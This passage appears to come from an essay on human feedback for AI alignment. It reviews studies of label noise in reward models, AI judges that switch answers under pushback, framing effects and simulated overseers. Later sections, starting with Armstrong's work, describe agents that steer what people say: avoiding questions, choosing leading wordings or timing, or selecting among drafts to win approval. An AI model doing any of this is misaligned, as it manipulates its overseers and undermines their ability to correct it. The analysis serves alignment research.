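Wu next tested how much wrong labels harm reward models by training them on a public set of 160,800 comparisons with some of the labels swapped at random. The average difference in score between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were wrong for a model with 2 billion.

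Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it ranks new pairs the same way as the annotators. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered this agreement by less than one percentage point. The drop was small because random swaps shrink the difference between two scores but, given enough data, can't reverse the ranking until they affect more than half the labels. Under the formula, if people prefer A to B 80% of the time, the difference in score is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. After random swaps of 20% of the labels, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the difference falls to about 0.75. The model is much less confident, but still ranks A above B.

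A change of wording can reverse a close preference between two responses. Suppose annotators prefer response A 55% of the time when asked which response is more helpful, and 44% when asked which is less unhelpful. That 11-point shift matches the corrected average that McDonald and colleagues found for moral judgments. It would change the difference between the two responses' scores from +0.20 to −0.24, so reward models trained on the two wordings would rank the responses in opposite orders.

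Wu's random swaps are therefore a mild test. A second test was more like a change of wording, because it reversed every label in a particular group of pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences, the smaller model's ranking changed for 23% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest differences changed it for 40%. Framing also changes human judgments mostly in close cases such as Eve's.

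Wu also had the damaged models pick the best of up to 64 responses, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, although the damaged model's scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Neither result is surprising, since labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, and the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. But a developer who watched only the damaged model's scores would believe the selection was working.

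Replacing the annotators with AI judges brings different problems. Wu asked 15 language models to compare 200 pairs, then calmly told them they had made the opposite choice and asked them to explain it. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. However, most of the models could look up their choice in their earlier reasoning. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

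Disagreement affected the judges much more. When Wu correctly repeated a model's choice but added that the other response was much better and the model should reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. This median covers 13 of the 15 models, because a coding error affected the other two. None of the 15 is among today's strongest models, and newer ones may be harder to sway. But a developer who replaces tired annotators with judges like these exchanges sensitivity to fatigue for sensitivity to disagreement.

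### Leaving out inconsistent people

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined what happens when developers leave out annotators who contradict themselves. They began with 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical chatbot exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, because they couldn't see what preference anyone might have about such an exchange. They classed 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. Another four cases looked like careless reading, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

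The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to annotators' answers in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' sense of what people could plausibly care about. It can't be used to determine whether Martin's opinion of Eve is missing or only distorted, because the coders had to assume an answer before sorting the cases.

In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent:

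| Pair of requests | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Where bank executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

Rewording the request substantially changed about as many people's ratings for the app as for the reactor. For the app, the changes nearly cancelled out, so a developer who averaged the ratings would see little effect from the wording. For the reactor, most of the changes went in the same direction, so a system that refused requests rated above 70 would refuse one wording and answer the other. However, a single researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and one of the reactor requests mentions "ignoring alarms", which some people may reasonably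 find worse.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey on framing, with only 15 participants. They report that about 13% of participants (two people) changed a rating by 15 points or more between equivalent wordings, and that average ratings moved by nearly 18 points. The second figure is hard to reconcile with so few people making large changes. The survey adds very little to the larger experiments on framing.

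Their most striking result is that removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency by grouping requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculating for each person and theme

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

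The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Leaving out the less consistent half would therefore produce a stricter system.

The 18.6% is best treated as approximate. It comes from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. In their appendix, they report that the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent people voted and for 11 when only the less consistent people did, but they don't show how these counts lead to 18.6%.

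Another problem with the measure is that it compares ratings of different requests. Someone who rates a question about privacy law at 5 and a request for help with stalking at 95 may hold both opinions firmly, yet they would look less consistent than someone who rates everything to do with privacy at around 90. Filtering on this measure may therefore remove people who make distinctions along with people who answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering improves the resulting reward models.

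Even a perfect measure of consistency would be evidence only that someone's view is settled, not that it is right. A developer who drops half the annotators changes whose judgment the system follows, and needs to defend the resulting stricter standard.

### Asking the question that suits the algorithm

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing people's answers to fit the algorithm that learns from them. Each such algorithm relies on a particular *preference model*, a rule for how people turn what they value into choices. If people follow a different rule, the algorithm infers their values incorrectly.

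In their experiments, a vehicle moves around a grid. It loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the journey. Suppose it starts five moves from its destination and can take either of two three-move stretches. On the first, it collects two coins but ends up eight moves away. On the second, it collects nothing and ends up two moves away. The first stretch scores higher on its own (−3 + 2 = −1, against −3). But if the vehicle then drives straight to its destination, the second route scores higher in total (−3 + 50 − 2 = 45, against −1 + 50 − 8 = 41).

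Many algorithms assume that people compare the points within each stretch, called *partial return*. Others assume that people judge how far each stretch departs from the best possible driving, called *regret*. Without any intervention, participants in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study mostly answered in line with regret. The researchers tried three ways to influence their answers: showing them the relevant totals, training them to calculate the totals, and changing the question.

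One group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question moved answers slightly towards partial return. The third moved them slightly towards regret, but that difference could be due to chance. Each group had only nine people. In a follow-up with groups of ten, the vehicle could enter tunnels that came out at random places. One question was designed to make people think about where the vehicle would end up. It shifted their answers significantly, but towards regret rather than the model the researchers were aiming for.

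The other two methods had larger effects. Participants who saw the totals, or who learned to calculate them, gave answers that fitted the intended model clearly better than other people's did. But when people learned to calculate regret in one game and then answered questions about another, the training had no detectable effect on the fit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both tasks had tired the participants.

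The researchers argue that even a perfect description of how people choose might not be the best one to use, because a different preference model could allow simpler algorithms, need less data or come with mathematical guarantees. As a reason to prefer one answer over another, convenience passes the test of being independent of the answer it produces, since an algorithm is equally easy to run whichever path people choose. It also makes sense to match the question to the algorithm, just as someone who records temperatures in Celsius should ask for them in Celsius. On the grid, the researchers could check the result because they had taught participants the scoring, and changing the question usually led to reward functions that produced good driving more often.

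Nobody has taught Martin a correct way to score applicants. Suppose the firm's algorithm can only add up points for separate items on a résumé. Martin's answers may fit the algorithm well if the colleague asks which applicant has the stronger record, but badly if the colleague asks whom he would rather have on the team, because he is then thinking about how people would work together. The better fit shows that the first question is easier to learn from. It doesn't show that the firm should hire on that basis, and Eve could fairly object if the firm decided this by which question took less computation. Convenience is a good reason to pick one question over another when either would tell the designer what they want to know, but it is a poor reason to change the designer's aim.

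### What annotators believe about the system

People's answers also depend on what they think the system can do. If Martin thinks the hiring assistant handles awkward conversations well, he may want it to phone Eve and ask about her gap. If he thinks it handles them badly, he may prefer a standard letter, even though his opinion of Eve is the same.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched the car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one clip of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, both legal. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 participants from each group, using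 only answers given with the highest confidence.

People who saw the crash video chose cautious driving more often than people who saw the good-driving video. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video, so the experiment doesn't show which video caused the difference.

In a separate computer simulation, Dandekar and colleagues gave artificial annotators right or wrong beliefs about how often an agent acts at random. When the agent never acted randomly, annotators who knew this trained it to an average score of 7.9. Those who thought it acted randomly half the time made it too cautious, and it scored 3.5. When the agent did act randomly half the time, annotators who knew this trained it to a score of −7.4. Those who thought it never acted randomly trained it to walk too close to a cliff,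 and it scored −8.5.

They also prove, in a simplified setting, a limit on how much such errors can lower the trained system's expected score. If annotators misjudge the long-run value of one action by δ, and each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, the score falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of one point lowers the score by at most 10 points.

Here a designer has a good reason to prefer one context, because the annotators must decide what the system should attempt, and for that they need to know what it can do. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing them a representative sample of its behaviour, which they distinguish from picking clips that push people towards the answers a developer wants. But the ideal belief in their theory is about how capable the system will be after training. That depends partly on the annotators' answers, so nobody can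 show it to them in advance.

### Two calls to a simulated Martin

In the cases so far, the model learned from people's answers and then acted or judged for itself. A designer could instead ask it to predict what Martin would say, and build an HCH tree from the predictions. Those predictions vary in a way that Martin's own answers don't.

Suppose the model has a lot of information about Martin, but nothing that shows whether his favourite colour is blue or green. A sensible prediction gives each colour a probability of one half. If every call to the simulated Martin draws an answer from that prediction, two calls will disagree half the time, although the real Martin would name the same colour both times. In effect, each call consults a different person who fits the model's information about Martin.

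This is harmless with colours, but in a tree the answers have to be consistent with each other. Suppose Martin either interviews or phones each borderline applicant, always exactly one, and the model's evidence doesn't show which. One call predicts whether he would interview Eve, another predicts whether he would phone her, and each independently returns yes with probability one half. The firm then does both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. Although each prediction is as good as the evidence allows, half the time the two combine into something Martin would never do.

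Taking a vote among simulated Martins makes the simulation look certain without adding any information about the real one. If the model assigns a 60% chance to Martin disregarding career gaps, a large enough panel will almost always vote to disregard them, but there is still a 40% chance that the real Martin counts gaps against people.

A better fix is to draw one possible Martin at the start and use him for every call. The model then has to represent how Martin's answers are related, which is difficult to check. A model that treats his answers about interviewing and phoning as unrelated will look perfect when tested one question at a time. A tester would have to ask the real Martin both questions, and even 100 questions form 4,950 pairs. A large tree may depend on how thousands of answers are related.

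The tree could still be useful despite this. People who differ slightly can work together, and the more information the model has about Martin, the more alike his simulated versions will be. But the tree then gives the verdict of a committee of people who resemble him, and copies of him might reach a different one.

### Scoring a simulated person

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched about 69% of people's answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The simulations therefore matched people's original answers about 85% as often as the people themselves did.

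Dividing a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency is a fair way to allow for random variation, but a simulation can score above 100%. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. They will match themselves 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that always gave their usual answer would match them 90% of the time, and score 90/82, or about 110%.

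The repeat survey also used the same wording as the first, so a simulated Martin could score highly while missing the effect of asking whether to turn Eve down. Park and colleagues did test some effects of context by repeating five published experiments with their participants and with the simulations. The same four results held up in both groups. The simulations therefore seem to reproduce some average effects of changing a situation, but this doesn't show that they can predict which individuals will change their answer.

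Later work suggests that individuals are harder to predict. Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked more than 2,000 people over 500 questions and repeated some of them in a later session. Their simulations matched about 72% of people's answers, while people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, which is close to Park and colleagues' result. But Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, tested simulations in 19 further studies and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between simulated and real answers. The simulations were 75% accurate, no better than simulations based on demographic facts alone.

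These two figures are compatible because most people give fairly typical answers. A simulation that always gives the typical answer will usually be close, but it won't show how one person differs from another. A designer who wants Martin's judgment in particular should pay more attention to the correlation. If the simulation mostly gives the answers an average manager would, the designer has unintentionally replaced Martin with an average manager as the overseer.

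### Models that lean towards "no"

Simulations can also have biases that the people they simulate lack. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against better overall consequences, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second experiment, most of the models also tended to answer "no", whichever option that meant, so rewording the question could reverse their advice. People did not show this tendency. Both patterns recurred in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

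Cheung and colleagues compared versions of models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes the biases. If so, developers may be able to remove them, and newer models may not share them. But the bias towards answering "no" is a particular problem for anyone simulating Martin, who on his busy morning said no both when asked whether to interview Eve and when asked whether to turn her down. A model with that bias would give the same two answers for anybody, but a tester might take them as evidence that it had captured something about Martin.

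### The prompt

Simulation does remove some of the contexts a designer has to choose among. The designer can start a simulated Martin in the same state every time, ask him about Eve in one order, then reset him so that he has no memory of the first attempt and ask in the other order. This would be impossible with the real Martin, and it makes order effects in the simulation easy to measure.

But the designer now has to write a prompt. It might describe Martin in a paragraph or include a two-hour interview with him. It might ask what he would say or what he ought to say, and present him as a careful manager or a busy one. None of this is part of the question about Eve, and the real Martin never sees it. With five wordings of the question and four prompts, the designer has 20 combinations to choose from instead of five.

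A good way to test prompts is to ask the real Martin about a sample of applicants under several wordings, and keep the prompt that best predicts his answers under all of them. This gives the designer a reason for choosing a prompt that has nothing to do with what happens to Eve. If several prompts predict him well and give the same answer about her, the choice between them may not even matter. But the test works only for conditions in which someone can question the real Martin, and an idealised overseer is meant to show what he would say in conditions he will never experience. Two prompts could predict every answer he has ever given equally well and still give different predictions of what he would conclude after a thousand years of reflection.

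## What changes when the system being judged influences the question

So far a designer, a colleague or chance has chosen the context in which Martin answers, but an AI system can choose it too. A hiring assistant may decide when to ask him about Eve, how to word the question and what he reads first. If developers reward the assistant for getting interviews approved, it may learn to choose contexts because they lead him to approve, and a designer can't accept that as a reason for choosing a context.

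### How selection makes rare effects common

Suppose Martin is torn about Eve and would say yes on any given day with probability 0.5, independently of the other days. Eve's chances are the same whether a colleague asks him on Tuesday or Wednesday. But suppose developers have optimised an assistant to get a yes, and it can predict his answer on each day. It fails only if he would say no on both days, so it gets a yes 75% of the time, or about 97% of the time if it can choose from five days. Martin's changes of mind are random and would average out if nobody selected among them. When the assistant selects the day, a normally harmless scheduling choice can turn a no into a yes.

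Selection also makes rare effects of wording more likely to occur. Suppose that one in a hundred natural ways of putting the question would turn Martin's no into a yes. A colleague who words it without much thought will rarely use one of them. An assistant that drafts 100 versions and can predict his reply to each finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 drafts, the probability is over 99%. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists this among the reasons AI systems might persuade people better than humans do, and compares it to having a team of speechwriters and using whichever speech is expected to work best.

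A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on the questions an optimised system will send. This is why the choice of μ mattered so much in Irving's protocol.

### An agent that learns its values by asking

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that already has some values and learns what else to value by asking people questions. It can predict their replies. If it expects a no to "Should I do action A?", it may not ask, or may ask in a way that it expects to produce a different answer. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired or alert, or use a leading question. If it has to generalise from a few simple cases, it could ask about either diverting the boxcar or pushing the hiker, whichever supports the values it already has.

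In Armstrong's main example, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks it equally likely that it should produce cakes or deaths, and it has worked out that its programmer would say cakes if asked. If it asks, it will value only cakes and bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would go out of its way to ask.

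The agent knows what it would learn and still doesn't believe it. Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. For every action a and every set of values u,

E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct)

The agent can still learn, but it can't expect any action to move its beliefs about values in a particular direction. Armstrong shows that the rule must also hold given any further fact, or the agent might, for example, avoid hearing that the right option is whichever one is harder. He admits it isn't clear how to design such an agent.

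The rule can allow for framing. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that interviewing Eve is right. If it is right, Martin favours it 50% of the time when asked whether to interview her and 95% of the time when asked whether to turn her down. If it is wrong, he favours it 10% and 65% of the time. Bayes' theorem then gives these results:

| Question to Martin | Chance that he favours an interview | Assistant's belief if he does | Assistant's belief if he doesn't | Average belief afterwards |
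|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to interview her | 30% | 83% | 36% | 50% |
| Whether to turn her down | 80% | 59% | 13% | 50% |

Neither wording changes the assistant's belief on average, because the assistant gives a yes less weight when the wording makes a yes more likely. But the designer has to supply the four percentages, which requires knowing how often each wording leads Martin to the wrong answer. Under the third view, his answers alone couldn't provide that information.

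The rule also constrains only the assistant's beliefs, not the decisions based on them. If the firm interviews Eve whenever the assistant's belief is above 50%, she gets an interview 30% of the time with the first wording and 80% of the time with the second. Someone who wanted her interviewed regardless could gain by choosing the second wording, even though the assistant drew the correct conclusion from every answer.

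Armstrong's other design adjusts the agent's score whenever its values change, to cancel any gain or loss. The agent is then indifferent to such changes and has no motive to steer the questions. But it is supposed to be indifferent only to legitimate changes, and Armstrong doesn't define which changes are legitimate.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the goal the agent learns depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. It offers a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an assistant could aim at what Martin would have said if it had sent him every application in order of arrival, with one fixed question. The assistant then gains nothing by rearranging the files, but somebody still has to choose the question.

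### One bad copy or one bad question

Christiano's voting scheme protects a group from a copy that fails by chance, but not from an input on which every copy fails, which he calls an *attack*. For example, a clever argument might persuade any copy who reads it to sabotage the group's work. *Security amplification* is the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members.

His proposal is to limit what each copy sees. The group splits a question into simpler and simpler pieces until, he hopes, each piece is too simple to contain an attack. He measures simplicity by imagining that he makes up questions at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that he comes up with question Q, its complexity in bits is

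k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

A question with a one-in-a-million chance of arising has a complexity of about 20 bits. If the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the pieces at the bottom of the tree, no copy of that person needs to see an attack. A group made up of such groups should be even harder to attack.

Splitting a question tends to make it simpler because many different questions lead to the same piece. A copy asked to find out when something happened can't tell whether the original question was about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano calculates that if each question has 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

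He also suggests testing how simple an attack can be. Ten people who each made up a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions (27 bits) contain no attack, and unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (100 bits). He isn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear, and he expects a better definition of complexity to replace his own.

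### What a copy loses by seeing less

The same limit removes things a person needs to judge well. Wei Dai gave the example of a bilingual person who can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, so the skill can't be split into steps. If no copy may read a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, the group may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough such overseers together could still solve arbitrarily hard problems by drawing on outside information.

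Judging an applicant may be more like translating than multiplying. Suppose one copy of Martin sees the dates of Eve's gap, another sees a line in her letter about her father's illness, and a third sees a reference that calls her dependable. An eloquent letter can't sway them, because none of them reads the whole thing. But they also won't connect the three facts unless a copy higher up asks the right question.

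Protecting every copy doesn't make the whole group safe. Christiano imagines that one copy answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which behaviour is best according to that answer. Each step looks harmless, but together they lead the group to pursue its own description of the user's values, which may be wrong, instead of helping the user. He thinks the copies would need to recognise this danger themselves, and that good sense alone probably wouldn't be enough.

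### Showing evaluators both sides

A designer could instead show the judge more, including the case against whatever the system recommends. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and argue that researchers have studied these judgements too little. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments relevant to the designer's choice.

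In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could discuss each question with a chatbot that answered three of the four correctly. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both options. Their final answers were 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who always accepted the chatbot's answer would have scored 75%.

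Reading both sides did make people harder to sway. On average, the conversation raised the odds they gave the chatbot's answer about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. That advantage has little effect on overall accuracy when the chatbot is wrong only a quarter of the time, but it would matter much more if an optimised system made such cases common.

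The second experiment gave people more time and information. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions. For each one, they read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. People who had it got 73% of the questions right, and the others got 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This happened even among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each of up to 45 correct answers.

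Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of the 106. The group was too small to show how seeing GPT-4's answer first affects people, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.

Idealising a judge usually means giving them more time and information. Here, these increased people's trust in wrong answers, which is awkward for the first view. But 20 minutes of searching is far from ideal reflection, the questions were about facts, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. Recchia and colleagues also caution that their null results apply only to the simple procedures they tested. Designers can still draw a modest lesson, that "let the judge do research" is an incomplete instruction unless it specifies what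 the judge has read beforehand.

### Persuasion by volume

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and human persuaders change people's minds. Across four experiments, nearly 7,000 people had text conversations with one or the other. Most conversations were about a British policy, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies themselves and prepared for about eight hours.

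The AI systems' lead depended on how much they wrote. When the researchers limited them to human-length replies at human speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching. This seemingly minor change to the interface shifted people's average answer by about four points.

The number of claims a partner made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

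A person who learns many relevant facts may sensibly change their mind, so the shift in opinion doesn't by itself show that anyone was misled. The failure to notice inaccurate claims is more worrying for a designer who relies on a judge. Still, the conversations lasted about 14 minutes and nobody argued the other side. An idealised judge with time to check claims and an opponent to challenge them would be better placed to notice inaccuracies. The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the results leave open whether a hiring assistant would learn to do this in training without being told to.

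### Would Martin endorse the influence?

One proposed way to tell help from manipulation is that an influence is legitimate if the person would endorse it on learning of it. Martin would probably thank an assistant for showing him Eve's work samples before her résumé, and object if it had waited until he was exhausted. The test gives sensible results in both cases, and the designer can use it without a theory of manipulation.

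But the verdict can depend on when he learns of the influence. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 re-rated the policies they had discussed, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers didn't ask whether people endorsed having had the conversation, but someone who still holds the new opinion has a reason to defend how they formed it, while someone who has returned to the old one may feel they were manipulated.

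Martin's verdict can also depend on how the act is described to him. "The assistant showed you her best work first" and "The assistant arranged the file so that you would say yes" could both be true of the same act, but he might endorse it under the first description and resent it under the second. If the assistant writes the explanation, it can choose the description too.

If Martin is asked before the influence takes place, his approval can't be a product of it, but the other problems remain. He might also refuse something that would have helped him, such as a blunt correction he would be grateful for a week later.

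Even if the explanation is perfectly neutral, Martin may endorse influences that pull in opposite directions. If he reads the work samples first and favours Eve, he may say that a manager should start with the work. But he may reject her if he reads the résumé first, and then say that a manager should know the risks before being charmed. Both orders pass the test, although Eve gets an interview under only one. The test can therefore exclude some influences, but it provides no way to choose among those that pass.

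### Influences that fail however anyone asks

A defender of the test can reply that some influences fail under any reasonable way of asking. Armstrong lists influences ranging from timing and leading questions to bribes, threats, and an agent that takes over the communication channel and sends itself the answers it prefers. In the last case, Martin hasn't answered, so there is nothing to endorse. He also wouldn't endorse a threat, whether he heard about it that afternoon or ten months later, as long as he was free to say so. Most lies fail too, because he only has to learn that a claim was false to reject its influence. He may need someone else to tell him, since people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments rarely noticed false claims.

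I think this reply is right, and it lets a designer exclude the worst influences without deciding whether work samples should come before résumés. But the assistant can still select among the influences that remain. Suppose the exclusions reduce the share of wordings that would turn Martin's no into a yes from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. An assistant that drafts 100 versions then has about a 10% chance of finding one, down from 63%, but if it drafts 1,000, the chance is 63% again.

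The designer therefore also has to limit how much the assistant can choose. Drawing the wording at random would prevent the assistant from picking it, just as it prevents Eve's recruiter from doing so. The colleague could also draw the day at random. Tuesday may still be an arbitrary day to ask him, but nobody will have picked it because he was going to say yes.
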